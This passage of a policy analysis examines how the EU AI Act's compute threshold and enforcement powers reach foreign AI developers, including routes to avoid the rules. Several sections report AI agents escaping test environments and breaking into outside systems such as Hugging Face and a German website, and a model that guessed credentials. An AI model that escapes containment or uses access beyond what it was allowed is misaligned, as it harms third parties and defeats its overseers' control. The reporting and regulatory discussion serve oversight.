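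The Commission's August 2026 requests for information could eventually provide better evidence. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that some went to companies in Asia, which may include China but could also mean Japan or South Korea. Mätzler adds that the AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55. If Moonshot received and answered those questions, the line would have had a practical effect on a Chinese developer. A request alone would show only that the Commission considered the company within its jurisdiction.

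### China's own rules

Chinese law does not use training compute to decide which models carry extra duties. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative service to the public in mainland China is responsible for the service's content. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, further measures have required AI-generated content to carry labels, some visible to users and some embedded in the file's metadata. These duties depend on what the service does and who can use it. A small chatbot open to the public may need to be filed, while a much larger model that a company uses only for internal research falls outside the 2023 measures. A Chinese developer therefore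 has no domestic compute threshold to align with the EU's, and its existing paperwork does not show whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP.

### Why Chinese developers might stay away

The companies have said little about the Code, so the available explanations are mostly inference. Ignorance is unlikely, because Chinese business media have covered the Act closely. For example, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) described the AI Office's new enforcement powers and the Act's reach beyond the EU.

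Zhang's article in Huxiu offers another explanation, that Chinese developers may face conflicting pressures from Beijing and Brussels. The article concerns the labelling code, but the explanation could also apply to the general-purpose AI Code. Beijing is considering limits on the export of frontier models, and a company that runs its model on European servers for European customers may already need to check whether it is exporting controlled technology or data. If Chinese companies signed EU codes and promoted their open models heavily in Europe, Beijing might respond by restricting the release of model weights. Companies that stay out face case-by-case scrutiny in Brussels and lose influence over how officials interpret the rules.

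The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Signing does not transfer any technology, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek have transferred some by publishing their weights, without signing. Lenovo's signature on the labelling code also shows that Chinese companies can sign EU codes, although Lenovo, mainly a hardware company, has much less at stake. The general-purpose AI Code does raise a concern that Zhang does not discuss, which is that a Chinese company might hesitate to send a foreign authority a model report on a model its own government regards as strategic. But Article 55 and the Commission's powers to request information also apply to non-signatories, so refusing to sign would not protect the company for long.

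Many Chinese developers have a simpler reason not to sign, which is that the Code offers them little. Its longest chapter, Safety and Security, is irrelevant to a company whose models are all below 10^25 FLOP. If those models are also open source, the company is exempt from the documentation that the Transparency chapter helps with. That leaves the Copyright chapter, and a company may prefer to write its own copyright policy. This explanation fits most of the Qwen releases in the table but not Moonshot, which now has the most to gain from the Safety and Security chapter and still had not signed by September, two months after launching K3.

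### The pull of the European market

On Bradford's theory, European sales should push developers towards compliance, and European use of Chinese models is growing. Huxiu reports that Siemens, the German industrial group, has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and built Qwen into its software for managing products from design to disposal. It also reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92 percent when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Huxiu describes a political motive as well. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, and Claude Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. The government later lifted the controls, but the episode made European companies more interested in models they could run on their own hardware and no foreign supplier could switch off.

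However, Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators and national authorities worry about companies exposing themselves to serious risks by using cheap Chinese tools, sometimes without realising it. The economist Alicia García Herrero, whom Huxiu quotes, thinks Chinese open models have become more attractive to Europe but rejects the idea that Europe can depend on them.

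Wider use of an open-weight model in Europe may not put more pressure on its developer. A manufacturer that downloads the model and runs it on its own servers pays the developer nothing. If the Commission barred future versions from the EU, the developer would lose users and prestige there but little direct revenue. Bradford's first condition, that access to the EU market is worth more than the cost of complying, is therefore less likely to be met for open-weight developers than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which charge for access.

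Moonshot's new licence may change that calculation. It brings large hosting companies, including any in Europe, into a commercial relationship with Moonshot, which also sells access to K3 directly and offers an enterprise plan. Alibaba sells cloud services, and its partner Siemens would not want a model in its industrial software withdrawn from the market. These companies have more European income to protect than a developer that only gives its models away, so they are the Chinese developers most likely to comply, whether or not they sign the Code.

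## How far can the Commission enforce the rules on foreign developers?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes, have a model taken off the EU market and fine its provider. By 6 December it had used only the power to demand information, and had announced no formal proceedings or fines against a model provider. The powers give companies with large European sales reason to comply, but they are much weaker against companies that earn little in Europe. The Commission also still relies on companies' own reports of how much compute they have used.

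### Five powers and what backs them

The AI Office, which exercises these powers for the Commission, can first request documents and information. If a company ignores the request, the Commission can send a second, and ignoring that one risks a fine, according to Euractiv. Inaccurate answers can also lead to fines, the law firm WSGR notes. If a developer has no staff in Europe, its authorised representative there can receive the request but cannot make the company answer. A distant company answers mainly to avoid the later enforcement steps.

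The office can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a company for the refusal alone. Until August the office could only ask for access. In May 2026 Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to learn more about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with dangerous cyberattack capabilities, and to ask the company to make it available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

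The office hardly needs this power for open-weight models. It can download Kimi K3 without Moonshot's permission, but running it requires a cluster of specialised chips, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Officials can buy the same access to a closed model as any customer, but they need the company's help to test the model with its safeguards off.

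The office can require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. This power could have the most effect outside Europe if the provider changes the model itself rather than just adding a filter for European users. A provider with few European assets would weigh the cost of the change against its European sales.

In serious cases the office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised this possibility for "extreme cases" at a press briefing on 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

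Withdrawal from the EU market can hurt a company that has nothing in Europe to seize, because it cuts off future income. It works best on a model that the provider hosts, since Europeans who have already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it.

The Commission's last power is to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be €15 million, or 30 percent of a year's revenue. Above a turnover of €500 million, the 3 percent figure is the higher one, so a large developer cannot lower its maximum fine by selling mostly outside Europe.

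How much a company fears a fine depends on how much of its revenue comes from the EU. Suppose it earns 15 percent there, which is Siegmann and Anderljung's low estimate of the EU's share of the world AI market. The largest possible fine would equal a fifth of its annual EU revenue. Being excluded from the market for a year would cost it five times as much, so it would probably pay the fine to stay. If the company earned only 3 percent of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine would equal a full year's EU revenue, and it might prefer to leave.

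The Commission also has to collect any fine it imposes. Courts in the member states can enforce a fine against a company's property and bank accounts there, and probably against payments that European customers owe it. American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines, and Chinese courts are unlikely to be more willing. The Commission can easily collect from OpenAI because OpenAI's legal provider in the EU is an Irish company. A developer that publishes its model's parameters from Beijing and sells nothing in Europe could probably ignore a fine if it was willing to give up future business in Europe.

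The Commission would also have to be willing to use its strongest powers. If it ordered a leading model off the market, European businesses would lose a tool they rely on. The trip to San Francisco suggests that officials worry about Europe being left without such models. A developer that knows this has less reason to take the threat of such an order seriously.

### The record from August to December

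The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents before it could compel them to answer, Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

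The first formal requests went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, who represents some of the providers, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. A provider that had not worked out whether its model was above 10^25 FLOP would have been unprepared.

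The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had questioned two groups of companies. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected those models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release. It asked the second group, more than 30 companies, about copyright.

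The two groups may have overlapped. Borak and AFP, in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, both report a total of "more than 30" companies and include safety among the subjects of the questions. The extra questions about Article 55 that Mätzler describes went to providers of systemic-risk models, so the Commission was using the legal category that the 10^25 threshold helps define. Because the Commission did not name the recipients, outsiders cannot tell how many companies it placed in that category or whether it used their compute to decide.

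In September OpenAI's agents were in the news again for an incident, the takeover of a German website. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reports that Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report and was in close contact with the company. He added, "We have seen many losses of control recently." Three days later he said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order".

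By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the cyberattacks by their systems (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents, because they had happened during testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). A company can use the argument that the Act doesn't cover testing to contest a fine in court, even if it has answered all the Commission's questions. The next section covers this dispute.

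The Commission has also drawn on its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts it appointed in June. The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and afterwards contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. These match the further questions journalists reported in November, so the panel's questions were probably part of that second round. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

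The Commission's questions also cover incidents outside Europe. It expects to be told if a model escapes from a test in California, even if the model never reaches a European computer. If OpenAI or Anthropic tightened its testing because it had to explain itself to the Commission, the change would apply wherever it tests models. That would be stronger influence than the published frameworks show, though neither company has said publicly that the requests made it change anything.

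On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter said that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission can therefore get large American companies to answer requests for information, but it has not yet shown that it can make one take expensive measures.

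### Staff and declared compute

Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity requires expertise as well as legal powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. With more than 30 companies to question, that is about one official per company, even if the unit did nothing else. One model report can cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and few people are expert in all four.

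The Commission does have outside help. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises the office on testing and evaluating models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also set up a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for supervising foreign developers, because an engineer in San Francisco may know about a failed test that isn't in any document sent to Brussels.

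The weakest point is compute. A provider decides for itself whether its model has reached 10^25 FLOP and notifies the Commission if it has. One way to check its figure is to apply the rule of thumb to the model's parameters and training tokens. Another is to work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × training time in seconds

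Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. If the developer declared only 20 days of training, the total would be 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the model would appear to be below the threshold.

The office would need electricity bills, cloud invoices or data-centre logs to catch this. It can request such records from the company, but EU officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia without the local government's consent. Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, the office cannot tell from them how many tokens the model was trained on.

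False declarations matter most for models close to the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where a small omission could decide whether the presumption applies. The Commission could still designate such a model, but a unit of 36 people, rather than the company, would then have to make the case. The company would also risk a fine, but only if it was found to have given a false figure in reply to a formal request.

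In an open letter in November 2026, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including compute use and evaluation results. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined the letter. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the Commission should be ready to move from requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Their demand is reasonable, though verifying evaluation results seems more urgent than verifying compute. Most of the models that worry the Commission are far above 10^25 FLOP, and it is much harder to judge from a company's account whether their safeguards work.

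### Pressure from Washington

By March 2025, long before the Commission could fine anyone, the Trump administration had made clear that it considered the Act hostile to innovation and to America, according to Fortune (2025). Some members of the European Parliament feared that the Commission was trying to please the administration. They objected that the third draft of the Code made testing for large-scale discrimination and disinformation voluntary, although in their view the Act required it. The final Code's four compulsory risks do not include discrimination, and they cover disinformation only as part of harmful manipulation. This is consistent with the lawmakers' suspicion but doesn't prove it, because independent experts wrote the Code and could have had their own reasons.

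By November 2025 the Commission was considering a pause for parts of the Act after months of pressure from the Trump administration, large American technology companies and European industry, according to Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025). The Digital Omnibus then postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the 10^25 threshold and the Article 55 duties. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but it did not win relief for the companies that train the largest models. European businesses had also wanted the high-risk rules postponed, so the Omnibus does not clearly show that Washington can dictate EU law.

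Washington can interfere with enforcement more directly through trade. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. President Trump called the penalties illegal and "highly discriminatory". *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) reports that he spoke of opening a trade investigation under Section 301, the US provision on unfair foreign trade practices, and threatened tariffs if the EU did not reverse the fines.

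If a company's government retaliates with such tariffs, the Commission has to weigh the benefit of punishing one AI developer against the harm to European exporters of cars or wine. A developer whose government will defend it therefore has less to fear from the same law than other developers do. American developers may have more political protection than their dependence on European sales would suggest.

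The Commission has so far continued to enforce the rules despite the pressure. It sent its first requests for information under the AI Act one month after Trump's threat. In October, Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the Commission would "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules, as quoted by Bot Mutiny. However, information requests place little burden on American companies and give Washington little reason to retaliate. The fine against Google is better evidence that the Commission will act against a large American company despite the political risk, but it concerned a different law. A substantial fine on OpenAI or Anthropic, or an order to withdraw a model, would properly test whether the Commission will do the same under the AI Act.

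### A renewed push for a global agreement

The Commission is also seeking international cooperation rather than relying only on the EU market. In an October debate in the European Parliament, commissioner Jozef Síkela said that AI "knows no border" and that the EU wanted to work with others on model evaluation, verification, peer review and security. He listed the G7, the G20 and the United Nations among the forums for this work. Several lawmakers wanted talks with China as well as the United States, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

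That autumn, France had proposed a new G7 working group to coordinate safety evaluations of advanced models and share information about incidents. The Trump administration blocked it. In November, Democrats, many of whom had campaigned for AI safety rules, won both chambers of Congress. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU then renewed its push for a global pact, hoping that a weakened president and voters' anger at technology companies would make agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time.

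The elections may not help much. Trump still controls trade and foreign policy and can veto legislation. Javier Carbonell of the European Policy Centre, quoted by Echikson and Bologa, thinks that trouble at home could make him more active abroad. About two weeks after the vote, at talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that it could hamper innovation. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Any agreement before Trump leaves office would probably have to be narrow, such as an exchange of incident reports.

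The push for an agreement suggests that the Commission does not expect market power to be enough. Some members of the Parliament share this doubt. In September, when von der Leyen set out her vision of Europe shaping the AI race, they pointed out that most leading developers are based elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Virkkunen has given a more specific reason, that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to happen again. The EU can stop a company from selling a model in Europe but not from testing it in America, and an agent that escapes from the test can still attack a European server.

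The EU's requests concern evaluation, verification and information about incidents, where it depends most on access to companies and facilities abroad and where European sales secure enforcement least reliably. A government confident of its market power might also want an agreement, because its own companies would then face the same burdens as their competitors, but that motive would explain this focus less well. Síkela, Virkkunen and the French plan do not include a common compute threshold among their aims, so even a successful agreement of this kind could leave each country to decide which models it covers.

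## How can a model stay outside the EU rules?

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies only to models placed on the EU market, so a developer can avoid it by keeping a model in-house or withholding it from Europe. It can also train the model with less compute, leave the European market to another company, or supply the model only for a use that the AI Act excludes. A developer gives up little by delaying a European release or training below the threshold. In-house use matters most for safety, because the worst incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests.

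| Route | Free of the 10^25 line? | Free of the duties? | Cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house use | Usually, though some internal use counts as placing on the market | Usually; the Commission disagrees when a model escapes from a test | Yes during development, not once the model is ready to sell |
| Withholding from the EU | Yes | Yes | Only for developers with little European income |
| Delay | Until the release | Until the release | Yes |
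| Training below the line | Yes, but the Commission can still designate the model | Free of Article 55, not of Article 53 | Yes, for models behind the frontier |
| Modifying another company's model | Usually, up to a third of the original compute | Usually, up to the same limit | Yes |
| Leaving Europe to a company that builds on the model | Yes; the line then applies to that company | Yes, if the terms clearly exclude the EU | Yes, for open-weight developers |
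| Military or national-security use | Doubtful if the model also has civilian customers | The same | Rarely |
| Scientific research | Yes | Yes | No, because the developer cannot sell the model |

### Models that never reach the EU market

A developer places a model on the EU market when it first supplies it there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A model that only the developer's own staff use does not obviously meet that test. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat internal use as placing on the market if the company uses the model in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

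Suppose an American developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and never releases it. If its researchers only study the model, the model stays outside the Act. If the company uses the model to screen applicants for jobs in Dublin, that use affects the rights of people in the EU, and the Commission would treat the model as placed on the market. The case is harder if the model writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe. The Commission could call that use essential, and the company could reply that its engineers would have managed without the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. But the Commission's reading stretches the word "supply", and a court could reject it.

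The Hugging Face break-in turned this into a practical dispute. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents responsible ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. OpenAI said the unreleased model was mainly responsible (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during testing. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it took to be part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

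Lawyers who think the Act does not cover these incidents rely on its exclusions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, so an unreleased model under test may not legally be a general-purpose model. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

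The Commission accepts part of this. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, an unnamed official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

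The comparison is a good argument for having a law on such escapes, but a weaker one that the Act already covers them. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market, but whether a model comes under the Act depends on supply, and nobody supplied OpenAI's unreleased model to anyone. Article 2(8) keeps testing "in real world conditions" within the Act, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, not for escapes.

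The Commission has a better argument about models that do go on sale. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and all the developer's later work on it counts as part of the same model. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from development as well as from use. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market in July, the Commission could therefore ask whether OpenAI's risk assessment had covered the risk of an escape during testing. This argument would fit the reported view that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. It would not cover a model that the developer never meant to release.

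The duty to report incidents has the same gap. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in in any case. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on an incident's severity, and The Next Web points out that none obviously applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no concrete harm. The Commission's Scientific Panel is concerned that many incidents go unreported.

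A developer that uses a model only in-house is subject to neither the 10^25 FLOP threshold nor the EU duties. This costs nothing during development, since every model spends months in-house anyway. After that, the developer gives up the income from selling the model. That lost income has so far kept most companies from holding models back for long, but the more a company gains from using a model itself, the smaller its net loss from not selling it.

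### Models withheld from Europe

A developer that sells a model in America but not in Europe avoids the EU rules for that model. Meta tried to do this with open weights when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its terms deny a licence for multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Both released models were multimodal, so European developers could not lawfully build on either.

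Meta's restriction on Llama 4 excludes European developers but allows Europeans to use products that contain the models. An American company could therefore build an app on Llama 4 and offer it to people in France. Under the European Commission guidelines, a model's developer stays responsible for a model that reaches Europe inside another company's product unless the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including for such products. Meta's clause would probably not meet this requirement. A clause forbidding the sale in the EU of any product that contains the model would have a better chance.

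The 10^25 FLOP threshold does not explain Meta's clause. Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two released models, has 17 billion active parameters, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the threshold, so Meta had no Article 55 duties to avoid for the model. Meta had also used the same clause for Llama 3.2 in September 2024, almost a year before any duties for general-purpose models applied. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over data protection. In June 2024 the Irish data protection commissioner asked Meta to pause plans to train on Europeans' public posts, and Meta then postponed its AI assistant in Europe until March 2025.

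Competition law caused other delays. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones until spring 2025, and its live translation for AirPods until December 2025. In both cases it blamed the Digital Markets Act, which can require a large platform to open its features to competitors' products. Attributing all these delays to the AI Act would greatly overstate its effect, because the products would have faced the same obstacles if the legislature had set the compute threshold at 10^27 FLOP or left it out.

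Companies have nevertheless used the possibility of delay as an argument against regulation. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović and Soder (2025) mention providers' "anti-regulatory threats to delay European deployments" as one reason the AI Office needs expert staff. Prović works for that office, so she is not a neutral observer, but her concern is reasonable because an official who can't tell whether a test takes two months can't easily challenge a company that says it does.

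Releasing a model late in the EU costs a developer little. Suppose that a model sells well for eight months before a successor replaces it, and that the EU brings in 15 percent of its revenue. A two-month delay would cost a quarter of the European revenue, or slightly under 4 percent of the total. The developer must still meet all the duties when it releases the model in the EU, but until then it can sell the model elsewhere without having met them. Never releasing the model in the EU would cost the full 15 percent, which is a lot to give up to avoid evaluations that most large developers already carry out.

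US export controls can also cut off access to a model, as they did in June 2026, when controls on Anthropic's models briefly took Claude Fable 5 offline. According to Huxiu, French president Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that month, in front of Trump and the heads of AI companies, that an overnight shutdown would damage both European customers and the companies themselves.

An export ban is a poor way for a developer to escape EU law, because the developer cannot choose when it happens and loses customers far beyond Europe. If the model were already on sale, the ban would stop new use, but the model would still have been placed on the EU market, so the provider would have to account for what happened while Europeans had access. A ban imposed before release would keep the model outside the Act altogether, and the Commission would have no influence over it through European sales because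 the company could not make any.

### Models trained below the line

A developer can also keep a model under 10^25 FLOP, through better algorithms or by choosing what kind of computation to use. As a general rule the European Commission expects providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but its guidelines allow several exceptions:

| Providers must count | Providers may leave out |
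|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples they discard | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training any existing parameters that they merge into the model or start from | Training a larger model that teaches this one |
| Any other computation that directly updates the parameters | Training separate models that score answers during training |
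| | Experiments that help only by teaching researchers something |

The exception for a larger "teacher" concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick learned partly from Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters that Meta announced but did not release. If Meta trained Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of its Llama 4 dataset, the rule of thumb gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times the threshold. Under the guidelines, Meta could leave all of this compute out of Maverick's total. A developer can therefore use an unreleased model far above the threshold to improve a released model that stays far below it.

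The exception covers the compute used to train the teacher, but not the compute used to generate private data with it. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a teacher with 300 billion parameters generated 5 trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so this adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 6.6 × 10^24. If the developer generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, it would have to count all the text generated. That would add 3 × 10^25 FLOP and put the student well above the 10^25 threshold. If the developer published the text, however, it could leave out the compute used to generate it.

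The exception for teacher models also affects models close to the threshold. DeepSeek can leave out the training of the specialist models that taught DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which makes it less certain that V4-Pro is above the threshold. Providers' estimates also only have to be accurate to within 30 percent, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

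Compute used after a model's release does not count toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because the Act's preamble limits the total to activities before deployment. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the threshold even if it reasons for an hour about each question and solves problems that a larger model could not solve by answering immediately. But most of the training that teaches a model to reason this way does count. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many practice answers and adjusts its parameters according to their scores. The provider has to count the compute used for both steps.

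A developer whose model is below the threshold must still meet the duties of Article 53, apart from any open-source exemptions, and the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. But the Commission would first have to discover that the model matched the most advanced ones. The developer would have little reason to volunteer this, because only compute currently triggers the duty to notify.

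If a developer contests the presumption for a model slightly above the threshold, the Commission will take the size of the excess into account. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. Prović and Soder report that the Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time, so the Commission has some reason to accept good arguments from companies that have fallen behind.

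Staying below 10^25 FLOP requires no sacrifice from a company that never planned to train with more, which is true of most developers of open-weight Chinese models. A company competing to build the best model would have to give up the extra ability it could gain from another tenfold increase in compute, a much greater sacrifice than writing a model report.

### Models that someone else modifies

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can train it further. Under the guidelines, a company that does so becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the further training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

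For a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A hospital group that fine-tunes this model on medical records with 2 × 10^22 FLOP uses about a thousandth of the original compute, so it does not become the provider of the modified model. A company that modifies the model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold and becomes the provider of the new version. Because the original posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version does too, so the company must notify the Commission and meet all the duties of Article 55.

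When the original model does not pose systemic risk, a modifier that passes the one-third mark has fewer obligations. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only its changes and the data used for them. The fallback threshold for originals whose training compute is unknown, which Microsoft's framework also uses, is lower, at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^24.

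The one-third rule leaves a gap around the 10^25 line. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the first company stopped below the line and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative test neither would owe the Article 55 duties for the finished model. This can happen when the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the combined total can reach 1.33 × 10^25. The Commission could still argue that the modification was significant for other reasons, since the one-third fraction is only indicative.

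For safety, the larger problem is that a modification can change a model's behaviour with very little compute. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 prompts so that it would answer questions on subjects that China censors. Even if each example had 5,000 tokens, this took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A third of the compute used for the DeepSeek-V3 base model is about 25,000 times as much. Perplexity's purpose was benign, but someone who wanted to remove a model's refusals to help with weapons could use a similar amount of compute. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

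The original provider keeps its duties when someone else makes a small change to its model. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the risks of very large modifications, which implies that it should foresee the risks of small ones. If Moonshot places Kimi K3 on the EU market, its risk assessment should therefore consider what happens when people remove the safeguards. Moonshot cannot stop them from doing so, and a user who removes them for private purposes is not a provider.

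If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, responsibility moves to the company that brings the model there. Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has a licence that forbids use in the EU, and a Canadian firm builds a legal assistant on it and sells the assistant in Germany. The Canadian firm then becomes the model's provider, even though it did not train it. It would have to document a training process it never saw, summarise data it does not have, and evaluate the model for systemic risk. Few firms could do this, and selling the assistant would also breach the licence, so a clear exclusion would probably keep most such products out of the EU.

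An open-weight developer that earns nothing in the EU can exclude it with little more than a sentence in the licence. The developer then avoids both the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the duties, but the threshold still applies to the model, and the duties can pass to another company. Moonshot and Alibaba want European customers and would lose them by using such a clause.

### Excluded uses

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. But this exclusion covers AI systems, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the models inside them. If a developer sells the same model to banks and a defence ministry, the ministry's targeting software falls outside the Act, but the model is still covered because the developer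 has also placed it on the civilian market.

A developer could avoid this by training a separate model for military customers. Anthropic moved toward this in June 2025, when it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national-security agencies. Anthropic needs the exclusion for these models only if it supplies them in the EU. If it offered one to a European intelligence service, it would have a good argument that the Act did not apply, although the wording leaves some doubt about whether the exclusion covers models. The Act would still apply to the commercial Claude models in either case.

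The exclusion also ends when a system's use changes. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a military system used even temporarily for civilian, humanitarian, law-enforcement or public-security purposes comes within the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, which may limit the exclusion. For example, if an agency uses one system against both foreign spies and organised crime, its use could fall partly inside the exclusion and partly outside it.

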